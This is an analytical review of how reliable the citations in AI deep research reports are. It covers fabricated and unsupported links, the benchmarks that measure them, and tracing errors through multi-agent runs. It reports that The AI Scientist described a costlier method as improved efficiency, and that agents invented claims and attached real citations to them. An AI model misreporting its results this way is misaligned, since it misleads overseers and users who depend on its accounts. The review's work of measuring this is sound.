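A reader who is short of time will check a few citations and judge the rest by the result. If each citation independently has a chance p of being bad, the chance that all n citations checked are sound is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is bad is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Published measurements give realistic values for p. Rao and colleagues classed 3.5% of the links from OpenAI's tool as fabricated, in reports that averaged about 41 links. In Onweller and colleagues' tests, 23.2% of the best model's citations failed the check of specific facts. That model ran in the researchers' own agent rather than in a consumer product, but *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar failure rate of 22% for OpenAI's tool.

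| Citations checked | Chance of meeting a fabricated link (p = 3.5%) | Chance of meeting an unsupported citation (p = 23%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 73% |
| 10 | 30% | 93% |
| 20 | 51% | 99% |
| 41 | 77% | Nearly 100% |

Spot checks often miss fabricated links. A reader who opens ten links has about a 30% chance of finding a fabricated one. A report with 41 links contains one or two on average, and about a quarter of such reports contain none. This matters less because opening a link takes seconds and a program can open all of them. Rao and colleagues wrote one in 83 lines of code.

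A report with 41 citations would contain about nine unsupported ones, so a reader who checks five has about a 73% chance of finding at least one. Even then, about eight would remain among the 36 unchecked citations, and the reader wouldn't know which they were. A spot check can help a reader decide whether to trust a report, much as factories use sampling to decide whether to accept a whole batch of goods, but it doesn't do much to correct the report.

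A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it looks. If 45% of a report's citations were bad, five checks would all come back clean about one time in 20. Ten checks would all come back clean about as often if 26% were bad. To be fairly confident that fewer than one citation in ten is bad, a reader needs about 30 clean checks, which means checking most of the report.

The formula also assumes that errors are spread evenly across reports, and they may not be. If there were no bad citations in half of all reports and 46% bad citations in the other half, the average would still be 23%, but five checks on a randomly chosen report would find an error only 48% of the time. A sensible reader, though, doesn't choose citations at random. The councillor would do better to check the cost saving and the battery life than the population of the neighbouring city. Checking these tells her less about the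 report as a whole, but it protects her decision.

Checking all 41 citations in the bus report would take about two hours, assuming three minutes per citation. That may be an underestimate. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of how people check data-driven articles, 22 participants with software to help them took an average of 24.3 minutes to reach 6.0 verdicts, or about four minutes per verdict. At that rate, checking the report would take two and three-quarter hours, and the councillor would still have no good way of finding the winter audit.

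### The case for judging the report alone

OpenAI wrote in its launch post that the information in its reports is easy to verify because every report comes "with clear citations and a summary of its thinking". In its safety report, OpenAI also lists links to sources among its measures against hallucination, which is when a language model invents facts. OpenAI therefore relies partly on readers' checks to make its tool safe to use.

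A claim about bus batteries is true or false however the tool arrived at it, and the reader mostly wants to know about the batteries. How carefully the tool worked doesn't settle whether the claim is true, since a careful run can rely on a source that is wrong and a messy run can still reach a true claim. Evans, for example, eventually found a Japanese regulator's survey that put iOS at about 47% of phones in use. He probably would not have found it from the run record of a report based on Statcounter and Statista, because the record would contain only what the agent did. By checking the report against outside evidence, he learned both the answer and that the report was wrong.

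Reading run records is also slow. In Onweller and colleagues' tests, the leading models made between 73 and 211 tool calls. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), graduate students took about 10 minutes to compare a single sentence from a research system with everything that one of its agents had received as input. At that pace, checking 41 sentences would take almost seven hours, more than three times as long as following the links at three minutes each.

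The record can also mislead. The reasoning summaries that users see may not match the underlying reasoning, which may itself contain false statements. Software that reads the full record makes mistakes too. In a test on 50 sentences, Hirsch and colleagues' automatic method matched the human annotators' labels 76% of the time. A reviewer who relies on the record starts from the evidence the agent gathered, so they may confirm that the report follows from it without noticing that the evidence was bad.

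Deep research tools can still save a lot of time after the report is checked. An antitrust lawyer quoted in Understanding AI's *These experts were stunned by OpenAI Deep Research* estimated that a human would need 15 to 20 hours to compile one 8,000-word report. Two hours of checking would be roughly a tenth of that. Evans, who is critical of the tool, agrees that an expert who needs a 20-page report could do a couple of days' work in a couple of hours and "fix all the mistakes".

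### Objections and replies

In the week OpenAI launched its tool, Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey objected that a person would need "many hours and a lot of work" to find out whether the tool's analysis is sound (Waters, 2025, *New OpenAI Agent Turns ChatGPT into a Research Analyst*). Evans similarly concludes that if he has to check every number in a table, he may as well compile it himself.

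Whether this objection defeats final-output review depends on the report. Looking up a number again takes about as much work as looking it up the first time, so the objection is close to decisive for a table of statistics. It is weaker for a long legal or technical survey, because most of the work is finding and organising the material, and a reader can confirm a passage much faster than they could have found it. Rogoyski is also talking about the analysis, not just the citations. The councillor could confirm every source in her report and still have to judge whether the cost comparison makes sense.

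I find the objection about expertise harder to answer.

The saving Evans describes goes to people who could have written the report themselves, because they know the subject well enough to spot a weak source or a missing study. Other readers have little to go on besides the links. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that the tool may struggle to tell authoritative information from rumours and often fails to convey uncertainty accurately. A doubtful claim may therefore read as confidently as a solid one, which leaves a newcomer with few clues about what to check.

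Defenders of final-output review can point out that a newcomer reading a human consultant's report has part of the same problem. But a client can ask the consultant why they left something out, and the consultant has a reputation to lose. A user who asks the tool the same question gets newly generated text in reply.

Omissions are the clearest limit, because checking the citations won't reveal them. A reader can search again or give the same question to a second tool and compare the reports, which takes little effort and will probably turn up some missing evidence. Comparing reports won't reveal evidence that both tools miss, such as a study behind a paywall.

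Even careful readers miss claims. In *FactReview* (2026), a test of software that checks scientific papers, students with reviewing experience identified an average of 68.3% of the claims in a pooled list, while the software identified 88.1%. The software's model calls cost about $3.20 per paper. This is a better argument for automating part of the review than for abandoning it, since the software also started from a finished document.

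### Claim-level auditability

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, February 2026) proposes that deep research tools produce reports with claim-level auditability. In such a report, every important claim links to the specific evidence behind it, and the link records how the evidence bears on the claim.

The proposal stores these links as a graph of connected entries. A source entry holds the web address, the excerpt the agent used and the time. A reasoning entry holds an inference, its type (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the model that made it. A claim entry holds a statement and its place in the report. Each connection is labelled "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite". A "supports" connection also has a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the evidence backs the claim. A reader can follow the connections from any claim back to its sources.

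In the bus report, the claim of a 30% saving would lead back to an excerpt that gives 30% as a target, so the councillor could see the mistake without searching the city's review. Some evidence suggests that this kind of help works. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people verified claims successfully 94% of the time when software ranked the evidence sentences and revealed them step by step, compared with 74% when it gave them a selected set.

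Rasheed and colleagues argue that an action log is not enough, because it records what an agent did but not which evidence supports which claim or how the agent handled conflicting sources. Rerunning the steps doesn't recover this information, since the model may make different choices. Their main example is The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. It tried to make neural network training more efficient. Its method raised accuracy but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time. Its paper still presented the result as improved efficiency. The logs showed what had run, but independent evaluators needed hours to reconstruct how the claim came about.

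The example shows that logs are slow to use, but not that they are insufficient, since the evaluators found the error partly by using them. Readers of deep research reports usually have no such log, and would be better off with one even if it lacked the links that Rasheed and colleagues want.

They also require that independent reviewers be able to verify claims with far less effort than it took to generate them, using only the report, the graph and the cited sources. This standard is ambiguous for deep research tools. Two hours of checking might already meet it if the comparison is with the 15 to 20 hours in the lawyer's estimate, but if it is with a 30-minute run, the reader would have less than 44 seconds to check each of 41 citations.

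Four measures would show how well a tool does:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to sources, so claims without evidence lower it.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations whose source supports the claim strongly enough to pass a set threshold.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the tool reports.
- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

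Contradiction transparency would catch some omissions. If the agent had read the winter audit and left it out, the graph should show a source that contradicts the recommendation. But the measure counts only conflicts among sources the agent retrieved, so a tool that never found the audit could still get a perfect score. Weak sources would also remain a problem. Rasheed and colleagues want the graph to record how reliable each source is, but a person or a model still has to judge that.

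How much time and money the proposal would take is uncertain because it is a perspective paper with no tests of its own. Critics object that building a graph is expensive and that checking claims throughout a run makes it slower. Rasheed and colleagues reply that automatic checks of a graph take milliseconds per claim, and that a short delay is less of a problem than correcting a bad report later. Their figure doesn't include the time needed to build the graph. They also cite systems in which graph-based memory made agents cheaper or better at reasoning, but those graphs helped agents complete tasks rather than recording evidence for a human reader.

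The graph would need checking as well. If the same model writes the report and the graph's connections, a misreading could appear in both and still get a high support score. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) provides some later evidence from automated science. In a fixed-budget audit, 7.2% of the records linking claims to evidence in its system, XCIENTIST, were unverifiable, against 41.8% to 58.6% in the comparison systems. When people reviewed 20 selected records, they kept 14 of the automatic labels and changed six. They could look up evidence that the automatic check had not seen, so some of the changes came from better evidence rather than from errors in the check's judgment.

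## Benchmark tests of citations in finished reports

The spot-check arithmetic above used error rates of 3.5% for fabricated links and about 23% for unsupported citations. Other published rates range from 3% to 13% for fabricated links and from about 10% to more than 80% for unsupported citations. Nearly all of these figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. The researchers scored the finished answers, not the runs that produced them. Much of the variation comes from what each team counted and which systems it tested.

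### Dead links in ten systems

For their main comparison, Rao and colleagues reused reports that Du and colleagues had collected in April and May 2025 by giving commercial systems 100 research questions, half in Chinese and half in English. Of these, they analysed the reports from OpenAI's deep research tool, Gemini Deep Research and eight search-augmented chatbots.

The abstract gives a total of 53,090 links, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269, and the pooled rates match the smaller number. The larger one probably covers all 23 systems in the collection. Rao and colleagues left out the other 13, including Anthropic's research tool, which had produced only one link. They also left out three systems whose links all counted as fabricated, which suggested that those systems hadn't searched the web. The published range of 3% to 13% therefore excludes the systems that looked worst,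 and doesn't cover Perplexity's or xAI's tools.

A program requested each linked page much as a browser would. It counted a link as dead if the site returned an error, the connection failed or the request timed out. The exception was the "forbidden" error (code 403), which many sites send to automated visitors. The program then used the Wayback Machine test to sort the dead links into stale and fabricated.

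| System | Links per question | Fabricated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research (2.5 Pro) | 113.1 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 41.2 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 24.3 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17.4 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16.1 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 6.4 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 4.0 | 8.7% | 0% |
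| GPT-4o with search | 3.9 | 8.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 3.4 | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 3.0 | 7.4% | 0% |

At these rates, the average Gemini report contained about 15 fabricated links and six stale ones, while the average OpenAI report contained one or two fabricated links and about three stale ones.

Rao and colleagues pooled the links by type of system and found that 10.7% of the deep research links were fabricated, against 4.8% of the chatbot links. They concluded that deep research tools fabricate links at higher rates, but Google's Gemini tool supplied 73% of the deep research links, so the pooled figure mostly reflects Gemini's rate. Gemini's tool fabricated links almost three times as often as Google's chatbot with the same model, while OpenAI's tool did so less often than any of OpenAI's four chatbots. The researchers' significance test gives a p-value below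 10⁻⁵¹ for the pooled gap, but it treats every link as independent, and links in the same report probably tend to fail together. The data cover only two deep research tools, with opposite results, so they can't show much about such tools in general.

Rao and colleagues suggest that a model may blend the web addresses it has seen into a plausible new one when it combines many pages. They think OpenAI's tool may do better because it cites only pages it has visited, though they couldn't check this from outside. A model could also get a character wrong when copying a long address from its notes, so that the real page is at a slightly different address.

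The researchers also asked three newer chatbots 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. About 8% of the 168,021 links in the answers were dead, with rates ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the widest range, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a higher rate than average in medicine, but GPT-5.1 did not.

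### Gaps in the archive

In a footnote, Rao and colleagues call their fabricated rates "conservative lower bounds" because the archive's coverage is incomplete. But they also explain there that a missing copy makes a real page look fabricated, which would raise the rate. Elsewhere they write that incomplete coverage can cause fabricated links to count as stale. A gap in the archive can't do that, because a link counts as stale only when the archive has a copy.

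So gaps by themselves can only raise the measured fabricated rate. The size of the effect depends on what share of the real pages that have since died is missing from the archive. If that share is m, then:

true fabricated rate = dead rate − stale rate ÷ (1 − m)

If the archive missed a fifth of those pages, Gemini's rate would fall from 13.3% to 12.0% and OpenAI's from 3.5% to about 1.9%. If it missed 35%, OpenAI's rate would be about zero and Gemini's would still be 10.5%. A gap that large is possible. *How Much of the Web Is Archived?* (Ainsworth et al., 2013) estimated that between 35% and 90% of web addresses had at least one archived copy, depending on the sample. That estimate is old, and research tools probably cite better-known pages than average, so the true gap may well be smaller. Coverage also varies by language, and half of the questions were in Chinese.

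Probably fewer of the links were dead when the reports were written. Du and colleagues collected the reports in spring 2025 and Rao and colleagues published in 2026, so some pages may have disappeared in between.

Two other features of the method lower the fabricated rate. Some websites return a normal-looking page for any address, so a fabricated link to one of them counts as working. The method can also miss fabricated links to sites that block automated visitors. In the expert questions, 6.6% to 17.0% of each chatbot's links returned the "forbidden" error, mostly from academic publishers. The researchers opened 600 ambiguous links in a real browser and reported that 99.7% of the "forbidden" ones were not dead. But only 15.9% of the "forbidden" links opened as normal pages, and 83.8% led to a paywall or another block. A fabricated address on a publisher's site could easily meet the same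 block, so a block doesn't show that the page exists.

The published data aren't enough to tell whether the upward or downward errors are larger. Gemini's high rate and the ranking of the two tools seem reliable, because Gemini's apparent fabrications could all be real pages only if the archive had missed about 72% of real pages that are now dead. OpenAI's 3.5% rate is much less certain.

The zeros in the stale column may also be unreliable. OpenAI's four chatbots produced about 109 dead links, and the archive had no copies of any of them. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots wrote those addresses without retrieving them. But the archive might have failed to find its copies for a more ordinary reason, such as a tracking tag at the end of each address.

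### Automatic link checking

Rao and colleagues turned their method into a free program called urlhealth, which sorts links into live, dead, likely fabricated and unknown. It needs no language model, so it costs very little to run. They gave it to three chatbots for 435 of the expert questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could call urlhealth while they wrote and replace any link that failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its answer first and checked the links in a separate turn.

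The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The researchers therefore report rates under 1% for all three, but in their detailed results they class another 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as likely fabricated, for a total of 2.4%. The difference may depend on whether the count includes links that the model proposed and later dropped.

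The unknown links, which made up 10% to 20% of the total, add a few more bad ones. In the browser check, 8.5% to 13.5% of such links were truly dead, depending on the model. If the same shares apply here, about 2% of Claude's and Gemini's links and 4.6% of GPT-5.1's were still bad, which is a clear improvement for such a simple program.

The checker works only if the model acts on its results. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, called the checker but kept proposing links the checker had already flagged, in one case through 14 rounds of correction. Its final answers had a 7.5% failure rate. The tests covered chatbots answering single questions, so it is unclear how the checker would perform in a half-hour run with more than 100 links.

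The tests also measured whether the replacement links worked, not whether the new pages supported the claims. A model replacing a link for a sentence it has already written could choose any live page on the topic. The checker would then turn a fabricated link into an unsupported citation, which is harder to find. To rule this out, researchers would have to check whether the cited pages support the claims in the same answers before and after the correction.

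### Do the cited pages support the claims?

Du and colleagues tested whether cited pages supported the statements in the reports that Rao and colleagues later reused. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted each statement that had a link and merged repeats of the same fact. Software then fetched the text of the linked page, and the model judged whether the text supported the statement. The researchers averaged citation accuracy across reports, counting a report without citations as zero.

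| Tool | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report | Unsupported citations per report (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 | 3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 | 2 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 | 25 |
| OpenAI deep research | 78.0% | 40.8 | 12 |

The last column is approximate because it applies an average accuracy to an average count. A percentage alone can mislead. Gemini's accuracy was slightly higher than OpenAI's, but its average report contained far more supported citations and about twice as many unsupported ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a chatbot that could search up to five times, reached 93.7% accuracy with about as many supported citations as Perplexity's tool.

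In a check of 100 citations, the judge confirmed 96% of those that people had marked as supported and rejected 92% of those marked as unsupported. If s is the true share of supported citations, the judge would be expected to report 0.96s + 0.08(1 − s). The judge reported 78.0% for OpenAI's tool, which implies a true share of 79.5%, so errors of this size make little difference. But with only 100 citations checked, the error rates themselves could be several points off.

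Dead links are a larger uncertainty. Rao and colleagues argue that tests of support overestimate reliability because they assume that the cited page can be retrieved. Whether they are right depends on how a test scores pages that software can't open. If Du and colleagues counted such pages as failures, about 94% of Gemini's other citations must have been sound, a higher share than for any other deep research tool in the test. If they excluded such pages, the share of all Gemini's citations that were sound falls to about 71%, and OpenAI's falls to about 75%. These estimates count only fabricated links as dead, since many of the stale ones probably still worked in spring 2025.

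*ReportBench*, a second test of the same two products, gives similar results. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built 100 research prompts from published academic surveys, using each survey as the reference answer. They ran OpenAI's and Google's tools through their ordinary web pages in July 2025. For each cited statement, GPT-4o found the most relevant passage on the cited page and checked whether the two matched. They did for 78.9% of OpenAI's cited statements and 72.9% of Gemini's.

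The result for OpenAI is within a point of Du and colleagues' result, even though the judge and questions were different. That makes "about one in five unsupported" a fairly solid estimate for OpenAI's tool in mid-2025. The two results for Gemini differ by more than eight points.

In one of the errors, OpenAI's tool credited a training method to "Kulkarni et al." and linked to a paper. The paper did describe the method, but Kulkarni did not co-write it. The researchers suspect that the name came from a related paper by Kulkarni in the model's training data. A reader who checked only the description of the method would have missed the error.

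Li and colleagues also checked statements without citations. Two Gemini models with web access voted three times each on whether a statement was true, and they accepted 95.8% of OpenAI's uncited statements and 92.2% of Gemini's. The judges could accept an uncited statement on evidence from anywhere on the web, but a cited statement had to match the cited page, so a true claim with the wrong link would fail. The results therefore don't show that uncited statements are more reliable than cited ones.

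The same study includes a rough measure of omissions. On average, the tools' reports included only 3.3% (OpenAI) and 3.6% (Gemini) of the references in the human survey. These figures are low partly because the surveys averaged 153 references and OpenAI's reports only about ten, so even a perfect choice of ten would have scored 6.5%. More informatively, 38.5% of OpenAI's references also appeared in the survey, against 14.5% of Gemini's, though a reference outside the survey isn't necessarily a bad one.

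DRACO (2026), a benchmark by Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, uses 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity. According to a summary by Rao and colleagues, systems did worst on citation quality and factual accuracy, with the best system scoring 65% on citation quality and 68% on factual accuracy. The scores are based on lists of criteria, some of which carry penalties, so 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the citations were sound. Two of the benchmark's creators, Denis Yarats and Johnny Ho, co-founded Perplexity, so they have an interest in how the company's own tool ranks.

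In their DeepTRACE audit (2025), Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues split each answer into statements and recorded which of the listed sources each statement cited and which supported it. This separates claims with the wrong link, which a reader might still verify from another source on the list, from claims that none of the listed sources supports. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems. Deep research tools also gave one-sided answers to debatable questions, which a reader could miss even after confirming that every link supported its claim.

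### Fourteen models in one agent

Onweller and colleagues at the accounting and consulting firm PwC tested more recent models than the other teams. They ran 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in their own research agent rather than testing consumer products. They took the questions from the benchmark by Du and colleagues and from BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure information.

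For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of the links worked. All 11 commercial models also cited a page on the right topic more than 80% of the time. They did much worse when the judge checked whether the cited pages supported specific facts, dates and numbers. Support ranged from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, and the three open models scored between 24% and 51%. Someone who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages could therefore be badly misled about how well the citations support the report's details.

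Newer models weren't consistently better. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% against 58.8% for GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2% against 76.8% for Opus 4.5. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Sonnet 4.5, at 58.7% against 51.8%.

Some of these differences may be noise, because each model seems to have answered only about 30 questions. Onweller and colleagues describe 130 questions, but every success rate they report is a multiple of 1/30 (for instance, 83.3% is 25 of 30 and 96.7% is 29 of 30).

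There are also several reasons to think that the support scores are too low:

- The judge failed a citation if the supporting fact was "absent or uncertain" in the text that the software had retrieved. Software often retrieves only part of a page, for example when it is behind a paywall or loads in stages, and a person who opened the same link might have found the fact.
- The parser applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. This is reasonable when a writer puts one link at the end of a paragraph, but it also fails sentences that the model never meant to attribute to that source, such as its own conclusions.
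- The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments, but they don't name the model or report how often it agreed with them. If it shares a developer with some of the models it scored, it may favour them, a bias that the researchers themselves list among the limitations.

Du and colleagues published their judge's agreement rates, which lets readers correct for its errors, but readers can't do that here. The judge probably doesn't account for all of the large gap between relevant pages and supported facts, since other teams also found many working links to pages that didn't support the claims. The exact percentages are less certain, and they shouldn't be read as error rates for ChatGPT or Gemini.

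### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150 for two models. The table gives the share of citations that passed the judge's check of specific facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
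| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers report the average of these two drops as 42%, but it is 42 percentage points. More than 92% of the links still worked and led to relevant pages at every depth. The researchers suggest that models lose track of which fact came from which page as they collect more pages.

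OpenAI's launch chart shows the opposite trend, with pass rates rising as tool calls increased. OpenAI wrote that the model does better the more it browses and thinks about what it finds. Anthropic's finding on token use is consistent with this.

The two results can both be true because OpenAI measured whether the model completed a task, while Onweller and colleagues measured the share of citations that supported their claims. Suppose a short run produces 10 cited claims and a long run produces 60. At Claude's rates for 2 and 150 tool calls, the short report would have 8 supported claims and 2 unsupported ones, and the long report about 35 and 25. An expert checking whether the report covers ten important findings would probably prefer the long one, but a cited claim copied from it at random would be much more likely to be unsupported.

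The systems also differed, because OpenAI trained its model specifically for long browsing tasks, while PwC ran general-purpose models in its own agent. Extra pages might do more harm to an agent that manages its notes badly than to one trained to handle them. Li and colleagues provide some evidence for this. When they gave the bare o3 model a search tool and at most five tool calls, only 31.4% of its cited statements matched their sources. OpenAI's deep research product, which ran on a version of o3 and searched far more, reached 78.9%, which suggests that longer searches don't always damage citations.

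The PwC results also have weaknesses. Onweller and colleagues don't give the number of questions or citations at each depth. A run with two tool calls can't open many pages, so the high scores at the top of the table may come from very few citations. With only 20 citations, a score of 80% would be compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. More than half of the fall in GPT-5.4's score happened between 2 and 10 calls, and another third between 100 and 150. Between 10 and 100 calls, its score fell only nine points, while Claude's fell 16.

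The depth results also don't fit the main results well. In the main test, the commercial models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%. If those counts are per question, GPT-5.4 should have scored below 40%, based on the depth test. Different questions or small samples could have caused a gap of ten points or more.

Claude's decline is steady enough that the effect is probably real for some models in some agents, but whether it applies to the deep research tools people use is less clear. To find out, researchers would need to run the same product at several depths and score the same reports for both task success and citation support. Until then, users who want one well-supported fact have some reason to prefer a short search, and those who want broad coverage will probably need to do more checking.

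### Why the rates differ

| Test | What it counts | Systems | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Links | 2 deep research tools and 8 chatbots, spring 2025 | Program and web archive | 3.0–13.3% fabricated |
| Du and colleagues | Statements paired with links | 4 deep research tools, April–May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78–90% supported |
| Li and colleagues | Cited statements | 2 deep research tools, July 2025 | GPT-4o | 73–79% matched |
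| DeepTRACE | Statements compared with all listed sources | Chatbots and deep research tools, 2025 | Model judge | 40–80% citation accuracy |
| DRACO | Criteria for each task | Deep research systems, published 2026 | Score against criteria | 65% citation quality for the best system |
| Onweller and colleagues | Sentences paired with links, including earlier uncited sentences | 11 commercial models in PwC's agent, 2026 | Unnamed model | 39–77% supported |

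Results depend heavily on the unit of counting. Rao and colleagues count a link attached to five sentences as one item, while Du and colleagues can count it as five. If the page supports four of those sentences, it counts as one working link in the first test and as an 80% success rate in the second. The PwC team also applies citations to earlier sentences, which adds more items, and probably weaker ones.

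The type of system may matter even more. Deep research products scored between 73% and 90% in the tests by Du and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. When Li and colleagues gave four general-purpose models a search tool, the models scored between 31% and 74%, much closer to the PwC results. So the companies' training and software for their research products probably improved the citations a good deal. A business that builds its own research agent on a strong model may not get citations of the same quality.

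The 2025 results for OpenAI's and Google's tools are the best available guide to the products, but they come from tests of the old o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro versions. No citation rate in the table comes from a GPT-6 model.

Research published in late 2026 gives some information about newer systems but little about citations. *DRBench Pro* (November 2026) lists the systems that earlier benchmarks tested. Many of these are still the o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tools, but some benchmarks cover Gemini 3 Pro's deep research tool, and one covers GPT-5.6 Terra. On a measure of how much expected information a report contains, Gemini 3 Pro's tool scored 39.1, modestly above the Gemini 2.5 Pro version's 34.9 and roughly level with the 40.0 of OpenAI's o3 tool, which dates from early 2025.

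*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (October 2026) still uses the citation measures that Du and colleagues published in June 2025, which should make its results easier to compare with older ones. *CompareDR* (2026) uses a model judge to rate whole reports and compare them in pairs. It covers 360 reports from nine systems, and its judge agreed with people on 69 of 80 comparisons. Preferences between reports don't measure whether their citations are reliable, so a reader couldn't use a high rank to decide how many links to check.

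## Tests that trace errors back through a run

The benchmarks above score finished reports, so they can count unsupported citations but can't show when the run went wrong. The tool may have misread the page, lost the meaning in a summary, or attached the wrong link while writing. Researchers need a record of the run to tell which of these happened, so most have worked with open-source systems, which let them log every search result, note and draft.

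### From web page to report

In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues published a study of three such systems: AI-Q from the chip maker Nvidia, MS-Agent from the model-sharing platform ModelScope, and TrajectoryKit. In May, these were the top three open-source systems on the leaderboard for Du and colleagues' benchmark.

All three divide the work in much the same way. A searcher shortens the pages that a search engine returns by copying out snippets, writing summaries or both. A researcher reads this material and writes notes with citations. The orchestrator assembles the notes into the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts the report chapter by chapter before the orchestrator edits it. Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone, because each agent mostly works from the previous agent's text and may never see the original page.

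The agents run on quite different models. AI-Q uses GPT-5.2 as its orchestrator and a much smaller open model, Nemotron Nano 30B, as its researcher. MS-Agent uses models ranging from GPT-5 nano for its searcher to GPT-5 for its orchestrator. TrajectoryKit uses one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, for everything.

### Testing each agent against its own inputs

Hirsch and colleagues check each agent's sentences against only the text that agent received. Checking them against everything the run retrieved could mean reading hundreds of documents. The method assumes that the received text is correct, so an agent that faithfully repeats a mistake in that text gets no blame.

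A judge model, GPT-5 mini, first copies out every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the passages don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination. If they do, the judge sets aside the passages that have no citation and checks whether the rest still fully support the sentence. Finally, it checks whether the sentence's own citations cover the passages that the sentence depends on. These checks distinguish four types of error.

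| Error | What the agent did | Example from AI-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Wrote something that its input doesn't fully support | A researcher invented commands for scheduling capacity on Google's cloud service and cited Google's real documentation |
| Reliance on uncited input | Used a passage that had no source | The orchestrator repeated a researcher's uncited remark about how to interpret models that choose investments |
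| Uncited output | Dropped the citation altogether | The orchestrator described Berkshire Hathaway's policy on its major holdings without the 1992 shareholder letter that the researcher had cited |
| Insufficient citations | Kept only some of the citations needed | A researcher cited a PwC press release for a $1 billion investment and for its share of annual fees, but the share came from other documents |

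A hallucination adds unsupported content to the text. The other three errors may leave a true claim that a reader can't verify from its citations.

The judge's 76% agreement with human labels was measured on only 50 sentences, all from AI-Q, so the true figure could be between about 63% and 86%. The humans also found the task hard. The two annotators' agreement was 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, before a third person settled their disagreements. Differences of a few points between agents therefore mean little, but some of the gaps below are far too large for labelling errors to explain.

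### One sentence followed through the chain

One AI-Q report included a sentence about the US Space Force's plans for tracking objects between the Earth and the Moon. The searcher had summarised several pages about a new coordination office and the test firing of a satellite. It wrote that the office would share tracking data with NASA, allies and civilian groups and put the data into joint databases. None of the pages retrieved for that query contained these commitments.

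The researcher repeated the commitment in its notes and attached two web addresses from the searcher. The orchestrator then wrote that the Space Force planned to put tracking data into shared databases, and cited three real articles.

Only the searcher fails the test, because the other two agents reported their input faithfully. A reader who opened all three articles could tell that they don't support the claim, but not whether the tool had found it elsewhere. Someone with the run record could see that the searcher had made it up.

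The invented cloud commands were harder to catch by the time they reached the report, because the orchestrator had turned them into a general remark that groups of machines can have scheduled limits. An engineer who tried the original commands would have got an error message straight away, but the vaguer remark contains no command to test.

### Where the errors began

Hirsch and colleagues ran each system on 20 English tasks from Du and colleagues' benchmark and sampled up to 10 sentences per agent on each task. The table gives the share of sampled items with a mistake.

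| Stage | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets copied from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's draft | No such stage | 61.6% | No such stage |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents did best when they summarized one page at a time. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarize each page separately, while AI-Q summarizes all the results of a search together. Hallucinations made up 79% of the mistakes by AI-Q's researcher, and more than half of its sentences contained something its input didn't support.

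The researcher may have done poorly because of its small model rather than its place in the chain. Hirsch and colleagues think the model is the more likely cause, but they didn't test the system with the same model in every role. A company that used its best model throughout might see a different pattern.

The study also traced the errors that reached the finished reports. In AI-Q's reports, 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation had one that supported them, compared with 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. TrajectoryKit still scored about as well as MS-Agent on a general measure of report quality, so a report can seem good even when very few of the sentences that need a supporting citation have one.

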